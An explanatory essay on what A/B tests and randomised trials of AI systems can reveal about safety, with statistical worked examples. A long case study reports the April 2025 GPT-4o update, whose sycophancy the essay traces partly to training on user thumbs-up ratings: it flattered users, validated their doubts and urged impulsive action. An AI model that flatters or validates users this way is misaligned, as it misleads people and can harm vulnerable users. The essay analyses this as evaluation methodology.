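# Individual differences as error: what randomised comparisons of AI systems can and cannot show about safety

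## How individual differences came to be called error

A randomised comparison assigns people or other units by chance to an AI system or a control, then compares the outcomes. Medical researchers call these experiments randomised controlled trials. Technology companies call them A/B tests and run them on a product's live users, usually to compare a new version with the current one. In both cases, the main result is nearly always a difference between two averages.

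Companies rely heavily on these differences. To test a new model for its Copilot coding assistant, GitHub picks a small random fraction of eligible VS Code users and divides them equally between the candidate and the production model, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). The developers of the production chatbot in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) run an A/B test for every model update and use the percentage lift in average engagement as their main measure of success. Trials of AI systems also inform safety thresholds and public policy, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026).

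The average outcome can improve while some people end up worse off. Those people may be the ones who matter when judging safety, but analysts usually report differences between people only as "error". This is why some suspect that randomised comparisons discard information needed to judge safety. Whether they do depends on what the experiment estimates and what analysts mean by "error".

### Two outcomes, one of them missing

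Suppose a study gives each user either a new chatbot or the old one, and the outcome is a test score a month later. Before anyone assigns the chatbots, each user has two possible scores, Y(1) with the new chatbot and Y(0) with the old one. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The individual effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect is the mean of the individual effects over everyone in the study.

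One of the examples in Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) is a fourth grader who follows either a novel year-long arithmetic programme or the standard one. At the end of the year, a researcher sees the child's score under one programme and can never learn what it would have been under the other. Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A light switch is less troublesome because one can flick it on and off and feel sure of both outcomes, but only by assuming that the switch behaves the same way every time.

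For the average there is a way round, and it starts from a fact of arithmetic. The mean of a set of differences equals the difference of the means:

average effect = (mean of Y(1) over everyone) − (mean of Y(0) over everyone)

Neither mean on the right requires both outcomes from the same person. If a coin decides who gets the new system, the people who get it are a random sample of everyone, so their average outcome is a fair estimate of the mean of Y(1). The average outcome of those who keep the old system estimates the mean of Y(0) in the same way. With unlimited data, the two group averages would determine the average effect exactly, which is what statisticians mean by saying that a design identifies a quantity. This works because the difference between the two means equals the mean of the individual effects, a property that medians do not have in general.

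Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, simulates 500 patients given a treatment that does harm on average, with an average effect close to −0.5. A "perfect doctor", who knows every individual effect, treats only the patients whom the treatment will not hurt. The treated patients then do better than the untreated ones by 2.17 on average. A "clueless doctor" flips a coin for each patient and gets a difference of −0.55, close to the true average effect. The perfect doctor gives patients better care, but the resulting data misleadingly suggest that the treatment is beneficial on average. The simulation's formulas imply that about three patients in ten do benefit, but nobody could infer that from the difference of −0.55 alone.

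The coin's guarantee covers the groups as assigned, and analysts can lose it by looking at only part of a group. One of the two engagement measures in *CharacterFlywheel* is "depth", the average amount of use among people who used the chatbot at all. An update that drove casual users away would raise that average without making anybody use the product more. (The other measure, "breadth", would fall, which is a good reason for reporting both.)

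Randomised comparisons assume that one person's outcome doesn't depend on which system other people got, and that each system is a single, fixed version. Both assumptions are hard to meet in trials of AI, because participants in the control group can quietly use a chatbot of their own, colleagues share answers, and models change. In *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026), the models behind a design tool's default mode changed partway through the A/B test.

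Even a perfect estimate of the average effect applies to a given person only if the effect is the same for everyone. Holland calls this the assumption of constant effect. When effects vary widely and we care about a particular person, Holland writes that the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it".

### What counts as a unit

"Everybody" here means every unit the experimenter assigns or compares, whether or not those units are people. In work on AI systems, a unit might be any of the following.

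| Unit | What chance decides | What differs from one unit to the next |
|---|---|---|
| User | Which version of the product the person gets | Skill, habits, purposes, state of mind |
| Patient | Whether care includes the AI system | Illness, severity, age |
| Prompt | Which system answers it | Topic, difficulty, potential for harm |
| Rater | Which system's answers the person judges | Strictness, taste, expertise |
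| Model run | Which model or setting produces it | Randomness in how the model generates text |

Variation "between individuals" means something different in each row. An experiment on prompts may show a lot about which questions a system handles badly without showing anything about which users it serves badly.

Even a single person can be more than one unit. Ding gives the case of someone who skips the aspirin one day and still has a headache, then takes an aspirin another day and the headache goes away. The person on each day is a separate unit with one outcome missing, so the two days don't show both potential outcomes for the same unit. The second headache might have gone away without the aspirin.

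Products built around conversation have units nested inside one another. In the design tool, a user works on projects over one or more sessions, each prompt creates a task, and each finished task produces one or more screens. The company assigned users to the two versions but measured, among other things, the share of tasks that failed. Because that share is an average over tasks, the heaviest users count the most, and repeated failures among people who open the product once a month would barely change it.

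The A/B test of a customer-service assistant in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) assigned 1,328 users to the control and 1,346 to the new system, but some of its results count sessions instead of users. Sessions from the same user tend to resemble each other, so an analyst who treated them as independent would overstate the result's precision.

### The t statistic and the split of variation

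Two group averages will differ a little by luck even if the new system does nothing. Analysts therefore compare the difference with a yardstick, the amount by which two such averages would typically differ through the luck of assignment. The standard way of doing so is the two-group t statistic:

t = (M₁ − M₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here M₁ and M₀ are the average outcomes with the new system and with the control, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in the two groups. The variances s₁² and s₀² are roughly the average squared distance of each person's outcome from their group's mean. Between-individual variance enters the formula only through the bottom of the fraction, the standard error, so the more people differ from one another, the smaller t becomes.

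A second formula gives the same facts as a division of the total. Take everyone's squared distance from the overall mean M and add them all up. The sum falls into two parts:

Σ(Y − M)² = [Σ(Y − M₁)² in the new-system group + Σ(Y − M₀)² in the control group] + (n₁n₀/n)(M₁ − M₀)²

where n is the total number of people. The part in square brackets is variation within the groups, and the last term is variation between them. The between-group part depends only on the difference in averages. Everything else that distinguishes one person from another lands in the brackets, and analysts call it error variance.

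Suppose 50 people take a writing test, and the 25 with an AI assistant average 65 points while the 25 without one average 60. The table shows the result calculated first for people who write about equally well, then for people whose writing ability varies more.

| | Similar people | Mixed crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 5 | 15 |
| Standard error | 1.41 | 4.24 |
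| t | 3.54 | 1.18 |
| Variation within groups | 1,200 | 10,800 |
| Variation between groups | 312.5 | 312.5 |
| Between-group share of the total | 21% | 3% |

By convention, a t value above about 2 is significant in a study of this size. The same five-point difference is therefore significant among similar people but not in the mixed group.

The analyst can recover the finding by adding more people, even if they vary as much as before. With 225 people in each group, t is back at 3.54 although the standard deviation is still 15. This matters for A/B tests, where the groups can run to hundreds of thousands. At that scale the standard error is tiny however much users differ, so their differences have almost no effect on the test of the average, though they still exist in the population.

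### Cronbach's two traditions

*The "Error" in Psychology* (Tafreshi, 2018) traces how the word "error" came from astronomy to be used for differences between people. Astronomers around 1800 measured the position of the same planet many times, and an error was the gap between a measurement and the true position. In the 1830s Adolphe Quetelet, an astronomer and mathematician, applied the astronomers' bell curve to measurements of different people. He also kept their interpretation, treating the "average man" as the ideal and a real person's departure from it as an imperfection, like an error in measurement. Later in the century, the British scientist Francis Galton looked at the same sort of variation but thought the differences were the interesting part.

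Today's statistical use of "error" owes most to Ronald Fisher, whose analysis of variance divides the variation in an outcome into parts with different causes. The part called error includes each individual's distance from the mean of their own group. Psychologists quickly adopted the method for their experiments.

By 1957 the two attitudes belonged to separate professions. Cronbach (1957) describes both in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, a presidential address to American psychologists. Experimental psychologists change the conditions and look for a difference between treatments. They regard variation among people who got the same treatment as a nuisance, and consign it to "that outer darkness known as 'error variance'". To reduce it, Cronbach says, they use animals with a controlled heredity, pick human subjects from a narrow subculture, or add cases until the averages are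 stable.

Correlational psychologists study how people differ and what those differences predict. Variation in treatment obscures these patterns, so they count it as error and need everyone to have had the same treatment. Experimental psychologists study the effects of treatments and count individual differences as error. Cronbach wanted a united discipline that would study how treatments and persons interact.

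In Cronbach's account, applied experimenters look for the one treatment that gives the highest average result when everybody receives it, while applied correlational psychologists try to raise the average by treating people differently. A company that runs an A/B test on an AI product and then ships the winner to all its users is following the experimenters' approach.

Psychometrics, the theory and practice of psychological testing, belongs to the correlational side and aims to measure individual differences. People who dislike averages sometimes mistakenly blame it for discarding those differences, perhaps because its textbooks use the word "error" so often. Classical test theory writes a person's observed score as X = T + E, where T is the person's true score and E is the error of measurement, the amount by which this particular score misses T. The test is meant to detect differences in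 T between people. Its reliability, the standard measure of its quality, is the variance of T divided by the variance of X. If everyone had the same true score, the reliability would be zero and the test would be worthless. Experimenters also speak of error, but theirs includes the real differences between people that the tester is trying to measure.

Half a century later, Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2009) found that experimenters still treated individual differences as noise. Their chapter, *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, borrows Cronbach's title. They illustrate this with a 1996 experiment by Bargh, Chen and Burrows, in which students primed with words associated with old age took an average of 8.28 seconds to walk from the room, and the others took 7.30 seconds. (Later experimenters failed to reproduce the effect.) A conclusion like "primed participants walked more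 slowly" is true of the average but not of every participant. Some primed students must have walked faster than some unprimed ones, but Borsboom and colleagues complain that it is hard to tell how many because the original paper gave no standard deviations.

Readers can still recover some of the individual variation that the analysis treated as error. The paper reported t = 2.86 for what must have been 30 people. Assuming equal groups, this implies a standard deviation within each group of about 0.94 seconds, nearly as large as the difference between the group averages. If walking times followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen primed student would have walked faster than a randomly chosen unprimed one roughly a quarter of the time.

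### The argument and three kinds of loss

The case against relying on randomised comparisons for safety can now take a form precise enough to test:

1. In the standard analysis, variation between individuals goes into the error term.
2. That variation contains differences in how individuals respond to the system.
3. A judgement of safety depends on those differences in response.
4. So whoever relies on the standard analysis discards information that a judgement of safety needs.

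The claim about the error term follows from the t statistic, as long as "error" isn't taken to mean "worthless". The calculation uses the variance, and good reports include it.

This variation can include differences in response to the new system, but only among people who got it. A person's outcome with the new system is Y(0) plus that person's individual effect. The spread in that group therefore combines how people would have differed anyway with how differently the system affected them. It also includes passing fluctuations, such as the effect of a bad night's sleep before the test. The size of the error term alone doesn't show whether individual effects vary a great deal or hardly at all.

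The link to safety makes intuitive sense. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that "mean effects can mask harm to subgroups", and OpenAI had favourable A/B test results for the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. But the link is still a claim about what safety means, and someone who thinks that large gains to many people can outweigh small losses to a few will want an argument for it.

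The conclusion leans on the word "discards", which runs together three situations with different remedies.

Sometimes individual differences are measured but left out of the published analysis. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes an A/B test on the shopping service Taobao Live in which 395,276 visitors got a new system for digital presenters and 1,581,494 got the existing one. It compares product-page views per visitor but gives no statistical test, p-value or confidence interval, so readers can't calculate the spread between visitors, though they can for the walking students. The platform must have been able to trace each view to a visitor in order to credit it to the right group. This kind of loss is easy to remedy by scientific standards, because researchers can go back to the data and publish more of it.

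Some information is missing only because nobody collected it, though the same experiment could have included it. Reanalysis can't recover this information, but a later experiment can record it. To learn whether a system helps experts and misleads beginners, researchers have to record participants' expertise before assignment, because using the system may change their answers. The trial guidelines list familiarity with AI and expertise in the task as the most likely moderators, meaning characteristics that predict how large the effect on a person will be. Outcomes can also go unmeasured. GitHub's safeguards against a bad Copilot model include counts of accepted, dismissed and ignored suggestions and a measure of whether developers keep using it. These measures might not reveal that a developer was slowly losing the ability to write code unaided.

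A trial that gives each participant either the AI system or the control cannot show the system's effect on any one person, however large the sample or candid the report. Researchers therefore cannot calculate the variance of individual effects from the outcomes without further assumptions, and it would be unfair to say that they discarded it. Yet the guidelines that sensibly ask for baseline data and reports of harm also ask researchers to report this variance.

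## Rare harm and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in an A/B test. OpenAI began withdrawing it within four days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It lists mental health and emotional over-reliance among the risks.

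The update may have pleased most people a little and hurt a few badly while the average went up, as the argument against averages warns, but the published evidence points more strongly to a different failure.

### From candidate to rollback

OpenAI scored each candidate model on maths, coding, personality and general usefulness in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts without users. Staff who design the models' behaviour also spent a good deal of time chatting with it, which they called a "vibe check". Safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mainly with malicious users and questions on high-stakes topics such as suicide. If the model still looked promising, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at aggregate metrics such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

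*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that a version staff came to call HH clearly won the A/B test. Engineers had made many versions of the update and chose the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores to test on users. People preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Return rates had by then become an important measure for ChatGPT. In its own account, OpenAI says only that the users who tried the model seemed to like it, without giving the size of the gain, the number of users or the length of the test.

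HH did less well in the vibe check. Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. The two accounts differ on how clearly the team identified the problem. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style, while three employees told the *Times* that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than its experts' subjective doubts.

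OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began rolling the update back, which took about a day.

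The *Times* also uncovered nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporting doesn't tie these cases to HH, which was live for only a few days. OpenAI then restored GG, a version from late March, and hundreds of millions of people went back to it. GG was sycophantic too, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time. A list of cases has no control group, so it can't show how many of these crises would have happened with a less flattering chatbot.

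GG's faults also affect what the A/B test could have shown. Such tests usually compare a new version with the current one, which was presumably GG. Any harm that both versions did equally would cancel out. Even with perfect measurements, the test could have shown that HH was worse than GG, but not that either was safe.

### Dilution in the average

There are three possible explanations for the favourable test result. Benefits to many users may have outweighed harm to a few in the average, OpenAI may never have measured the harmful outcome, or the test may have been too small or too short to detect the harm.

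Dilution is easy to demonstrate with numbers. Suppose OpenAI had measured every user's wellbeing on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. An update costs 0.1% of users 2 standard deviations, enough to take a typical person down to about the bottom 2% of the population. Everybody else gains 0.01, which would move a typical person past fewer than one in 200 of the others. The average effect is:

0.999 × 0.01 − 0.001 × 2 = 0.00999 − 0.002 ≈ 0.008

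The average rises even though the update has done serious damage. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so 0.1% of them would be half a million people. With these losses and gains, the average would rise as long as the update harmed fewer than about one user in 200.

A larger test of the same average doesn't help. With about 250,000 users in each group, analysts would have an 80% chance of finding the gain significant. A still larger test would make them more confident, correctly, that the update was good for people on average.

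Harm this rare also barely changes the spread of outcomes. If the harmed users were otherwise typical, the harm would raise the variance in the new-system group by only about 0.4%, so even publishing the error variance in full would reveal almost nothing about it.

Something like dilution may have happened to users' opinions of HH, since the average would still look favourable if most people liked it and a minority detested it. The complaints after the release came from what the *Times* calls OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, wonders whether the new version was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. These observations hint that the effects varied,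 but OpenAI published no breakdown of the A/B results that could confirm this.

Dilution can explain why OpenAI missed the harm only if the harm also lowered the average. On the metrics OpenAI used, the harm could have raised it. Someone who is losing touch with reality in long conversations with a chatbot may well give it high ratings and come back every day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who returned daily, for many hours, and note that the heaviest users in the MIT and OpenAI trial of chatbot use had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

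Suppose ordinary users go from 10 messages a day to 10.1, while one user in a thousand becomes obsessed and goes from 10 to 60. Average use rises by about 0.15 messages a day, and a third of that increase comes from the obsessed users. If the company treats the increase as a success, it is counting the harm to those users as a benefit instead of weighing it against the benefits to everyone else.

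### An outcome nobody measured

There is much better evidence that OpenAI didn't measure the outcome that mattered. The company says it had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy and that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show the problem in enough detail. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. According to the *Times*, OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and its investigators were looking for things like fraud and foreign influence operations. Anthropic, a rival company, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Lambert similarly concludes that OpenAI could not measure the signal that its model was behaving oddly.

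The ratings were also a poor check on the finished model because OpenAI had used the same kind of rating to train it, adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training rewards. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. If people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, training on ratings makes a model more flattering, and an A/B test scored on ratings then counts the flattery as an improvement.

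The same experiment could therefore have collected the missing information. OpenAI had already divided users between versions, and the conversations existed, so it could have scored a sample of them for sycophancy and compared the two groups. That comparison would also have been between averages, so the case doesn't show that comparing averages was the mistake.

The failure was only partly statistical, because expert testers had noticed something that the metrics did not show, and OpenAI overruled them. The company has since promised to block releases based on qualitative signals even when A/B results look good. It also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which users would try a model early and give direct feedback. Volunteers can alert a company to a problem, but their feedback is a poor guide to how common the problem will be among other users.

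### Too small or too short

The test involved a "small number" of users, but the sycophancy was common enough that even a small test could have detected it if it had measured flattery. Users noticed it almost immediately, and not only in delicate conversations. If the share of flattering answers had risen from 20% to 35%, for example, about 135 conversations with each version, all from different users, would have given an 80% chance of detecting the change. A larger test with the original metrics would have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked HH.

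The idea that the test was too short has a little more support. In its first statement OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. But OpenAI was describing how it shaped the model, not how long the A/B test ran. Flattery might please people for a few days and hurt them over several months, and some of the people in the *Times* investigation were in trouble for that long. A short test couldn't have recorded such slow harm. But a long test that recorded only ratings and return visits would have counted months of obsessive use in HH's favour.

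The size and length of a test matter far more for crises such as psychosis, which are rare even among hundreds of millions of users. To detect a change in their frequency, a company has to measure them and run a large enough test.

### A rate is an average too

The main reply to the worry about dilution is that analysts can choose what to average. They can score each user 1 if a particular harm happens to them and 0 if it doesn't. The average of these scores is the rate of the harm, and a randomised comparison estimates the effect on that rate just as it estimates the effect on a test score. Mildly pleased users can't cancel out a case of harm, however many there are, because being pleased scores 0.

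In the wellbeing example, suppose one user in a thousand would have suffered a collapse of that size without the update, and the update doubles that rate. About 24,000 users in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That is a tenth of the number needed to detect the small gain in average wellbeing.

The real rates may be similarly low. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These categories overlap. The *Times* calculates that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people. These figures don't measure harm caused by ChatGPT, since many of these people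 might have shown the same signs without it. But 0.07% is a reasonable illustrative baseline for testing whether a new version raises the rate.

Let p₀ be the rate in the control group and p₁ the rate with the new version. An outcome that is either 0 or 1 and has rate p also has variance p(1 − p). With n users in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is therefore:

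√([p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n)

The usual threshold for significance is, more exactly, 1.96 standard errors. Luck will push the observed difference above or below the true one. To have an 80% chance of passing the threshold, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference must be a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all. Setting p₁ − p₀ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives:

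n ≈ 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, calculated from the unrounded values. If the rate doubles from 0.07% to 0.14%, n is about 34,000. Detecting a smaller increase requires many more users.

| Increase in the rate | Rate with the new version | Users needed per group | Expected cases, control | Expected cases, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
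| 100% | 0.14% | 34,000 | 24 | 47 |
| 50% | 0.105% | 112,000 | 78 | 118 |
| 25% | 0.0875% | 403,000 | 282 | 353 |
| 10% | 0.077% | 2.4 million | 1,650 | 1,810 |

Few academic researchers could recruit 2.4 million people per group, but two groups of that size would have been only about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025. The Taobao Live test of digital presenters was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about a fifth from this baseline. A larger test exposes more people to a version that might hurt them, though still fewer than a full release, which exposes everyone.

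These calculations assume that OpenAI recognises every case and never raises a false alarm. The company compares its task to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that the flagged rate of 0.07% consists of a true rate of 0.02% and false alarms of 0.05%. If the true rate doubles, the flagged rate rises only to 0.09%, and detecting the change takes about 314,000 users in each group instead of 34,000.

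Tracking many harms also makes false alarms more likely. A company that checks twenty unrelated harms at the usual threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. It can bring that chance back to about 5% by using a stricter threshold for each harm, but this nearly doubles the sample it needs.

A difference in rates also subtracts the cases a system prevents from those it causes, so it gives only a lower bound on the share of people harmed.

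### When a test finds no cases

A test can miss a rare harm entirely. If a harm affects one user in a million, a test on 100,000 people will usually include no cases, but a release to a billion people would produce about a thousand.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate when nobody in the test has suffered the harm. If the true rate is p and the users are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no cases among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest rate still compatible with the data is the one that makes this chance 5%:

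(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If none of 10,000 users is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. That rate would affect about 300,000 of the more than one billion people who use ChatGPT each week, according to the user figure in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). To rule out a rate above one in a million, a company needs three million users without a case. Small tests can also miss rare harm entirely. At a rate of 0.07%, a test needs about 4,300 users to have a 95% chance of observing even one case.

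The rule of three only works if somebody looked for cases and would have recognised them. If a detector misses half of them, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. In April 2025 OpenAI wasn't looking for distress, so its A/B test set no limit on how common it was. The limit also covers only the period of the test, so a week without cases doesn't rule out harm that takes three months to develop.

A report of "no significant increase" needs similar care when cases occur in both groups. With 34,000 users per group and an observed rate of 0.07% in each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.04 to +0.04 percentage points. The result is therefore compatible with an increase of more than half, which among a billion weekly users could mean nearly 400,000 more people showing signs of psychosis or mania.

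### Harm measures in live tests since 2025

OpenAI has since begun to look for harmful behaviour during its A/B tests. Its safety report *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) describes measuring how often the two models gave undesired responses in sensitive situations. OpenAI warns that the error bars are wide because such responses are extremely rare and the tests relatively small.

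GPT-5.1 Instant, the more conversational model, seemed to handle emotional reliance worse than its predecessor, though statistical confidence was low. GPT-5.1 Thinking handled it better than its own predecessor, with high confidence. Results for mental health and self-harm ranged from neutral to better, all with low confidence. OpenAI released both models and continued to measure. The one high-confidence result suggests that live tests can detect such changes, at least when the changes are large or the responses are not too rare.

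Measuring after the release covers far more users, but once everyone has the new version there is no control group. A company can compare the new figures with those from earlier weeks, but it may then confuse the model's effect with changes in who is using it or in world events. To avoid this, it could keep a small random group on the old version for a few months, which would also help detect harms that develop slowly.

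OpenAI's safety reports from 2026 describe live tests more briefly. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports worse self-harm results than for GPT-5.2 Instant in offline evaluations, but no observed increase in undesirable self-harm responses among live users. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports no observed increase in undesirable responses among live users for self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance.

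The two kinds of evidence conflict most sharply in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), from August. In simulated conversations about self-harm with deliberately difficult users, the share of the model's messages that complied with policy fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1%, so the share of violations tripled. In live experiments, OpenAI again observed no increase, and it said it would investigate the disparity.

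Both findings may be correct, because real users are rarely as difficult as simulated ones. But OpenAI gives no sample size or confidence interval with these statements, so readers can't tell how large an increase the live tests could have missed. Suppose 0.15% of users discuss suicidal plans in a given week, and one in twenty of those users gets an undesirable response. To have 80% power, a test would need about 105,000 users per group to detect a tripling of such responses and about 22 million per group to detect a 10% rise.

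These measurements also cover the model's responses, not what happened to the people who received them. A bad response is a sensible early warning, but someone could come to harm over months of conversation in which no single reply broke a rule.

Simulations avoid the shortage of cases because researchers can make every simulated user a person in crisis. Transluce, an independent evaluator, simulated over 50,000 such conversations with 77 model variants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies for a report in August 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes responded poorly to less clear requests, such as roleplay about suicide. The results show how a model responds to a vulnerable person, but they can't show how many more people will come to harm after a release, because that also depends on who uses the chatbot and how its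 replies affect them.

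## Different outcomes are not different responses

The argument against averages assumes that the variation within a group partly reflects differences in how people respond to a system. Suppose several hundred pupils use a new AI tutor for a month and then sit a maths test. Their scores will differ a lot, but they would have differed a lot without the tutor too, so the spread doesn't show that the tutor helped the pupils at the top and failed the ones at the bottom.

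Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020), in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, warn against the same mistake in medicine. They simulated a trial in which patients started with an average of 25 points on the Hamilton scale, a common measure of depression severity. Patients on the antidepressant sertraline ended with an average of 12.5 and patients on placebo with 14.5, with a standard deviation of 8 in both groups. Researchers often call a patient a "responder" if the score falls by at least half. If every patient had started at exactly 25, final scores had followed a bell curve, and the drug had lowered the final score of everyone who took it by exactly two points, half of the patients on the drug would count as responders, and so would 40% of those on placebo. The label would divide patients on the drug into responders and non-responders even though the drug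 had the same effect on all of them.

### What one score contains

A pupil's score can differ from the group's average for four reasons. Some pupils are better at maths whichever tutor they use. The new tutor may suit some pupils better than others, which statisticians call a person-by-treatment interaction. A pupil's performance also fluctuates from day to day, and the test itself has measurement error, such as lucky guesses:

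score = group average + stable difference + difference in response + fluctuation + measurement error

One score per pupil gives the analyst only the total of that pupil's ability, response to the tutor, fluctuation and lucky guesses. Adding more pupils doesn't help, because each one adds one score and four unknowns. Testing each pupil several times would average out the fluctuation and the lucky guesses, but it wouldn't separate ability from response, because each pupil has used only one tutor.

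Three imaginary pupils show how much this can hide.

| Pupil | Score with old tutor | New tutor, same effect for all | Effect | New tutor, varying effects | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 55 | +5 | 75 | +25 |
| Ben | 60 | 65 | +5 | 65 | +5 |
| Carl | 70 | 75 | +5 | 55 | −15 |

In both cases the scores with the new tutor are 55, 65 and 75, and the average effect is 5 points. A trial that assigns many pupils like these to one tutor or the other would produce the same two sets of scores either way, so no analysis of them could show whether the new tutor had lowered Carl's score by 15 points.

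### The variance formula and its bounds

The two groups' variances do put some limits on how much individual effects can vary. Since Y(1) is Y(0) plus the individual effect, the variances are related like this:

Var(Y(1)) = Var(Y(0)) + Var(effect) + 2 Cov(Y(0), effect)

A trial estimates Var(Y(1)) from one group and Var(Y(0)) from the other. It doesn't estimate the covariance between Y(0) and the treatment effect, which is positive if the people who would do well anyway gain the most and negative if they gain the least. The two variances therefore give one equation with two unknowns, this covariance and the variance of the effect.

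To find the limits, write σ₁ and σ₀ for the two groups' standard deviations and r for the correlation between a person's two potential outcomes. The effect is Y(1) − Y(0), so its variance is:

Var(effect) = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2rσ₁σ₀

Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so r could be anything from −1 to 1. If r is 1, the right-hand side is (σ₁ − σ₀)², and if r is −1, it is (σ₁ + σ₀)². The standard deviation of the individual effects therefore has these bounds:

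|σ₁ − σ₀| ≤ SD(effect) ≤ σ₁ + σ₀

Both limits are attainable if the two groups' outcomes follow bell curves. With other shapes, the full distributions may narrow the range.

If both groups have a standard deviation of 10, the standard deviation of the individual effects could be anything from 0 to 20. At 0, everybody gains or loses the same amount. At 20, the new system reverses the ranking of performers, which is hard to believe of any real product.

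But a standard deviation of 4 is plausible. The formula becomes 100 = 100 + 16 + 2 Cov, so the covariance must be −8. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, 10 and 4, gives a correlation of −0.2 between the effect and the control outcome. A tutor that helps weaker pupils slightly more than stronger ones would produce a correlation like this. If the average effect were 5 points and the effects followed a bell curve, 95% of them would lie between about −3 and +13, even though the two groups had identical variances.

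### What unequal variances prove

If a system has the same effect on everybody, it moves all the outcomes by the same amount and doesn't change their spread. So if the spreads differ between the groups by more than chance can explain, the effect can't be constant. With standard deviations of 10 and 13, for instance, the individual effects must have a standard deviation of at least 3. The education researchers Anthony Bryk and Stephen Raudenbush made this argument in 1988 against treating unequal variances as a technical nuisance when testing the difference in averages.

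A smaller spread in the new-system group is also evidence of varying effects. The covariance must then be negative, because no other term in the formula can reduce the variance. *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects* reports a possible example from 11 trials of computer-based therapy for depression. The variance of depression scores with the therapy was 0.82 times the variance without it (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00). If the difference is real, the therapy lowered scores most among people who would otherwise have been most depressed. That might be partly because scores can't go below zero, so people who were nearly well had little room to improve.

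The inference has other weaknesses. A system that gives erratic answers could make each person's results vary more without suiting some people better than others. Unequal drop-out between groups can also change the spread of results. An effect can also be constant on one scale but not on another, since a tool that makes everyone 10% faster saves slow workers more minutes than fast ones.

Differences in spread are also hard to detect. Suppose outcomes in the control group have a standard deviation of 10, and the new system's effects on different people have a standard deviation of 4 and are unrelated to their control outcomes. The standard deviation in the new-system group is then only about 10.8. If outcomes follow bell curves, a trial needs about 1,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It needs only about 100 per group to detect an average effect of 4 points.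 Many A/B tests are easily large enough to detect the difference in spread, so companies could make this check by publishing each group's standard deviation next to its average.

A wider spread of outcomes matters for safety, even if nobody can tell whose outcomes changed, because it makes extreme outcomes more common. *Understanding variability* (Howes and Chapman, 2024) demonstrates this with depression trials. If outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, about 13 people in 10,000 fall more than 30 points below the average. If the standard deviation rises to 11 and the average stays the same, about 32 do.

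### The dispute over antidepressants

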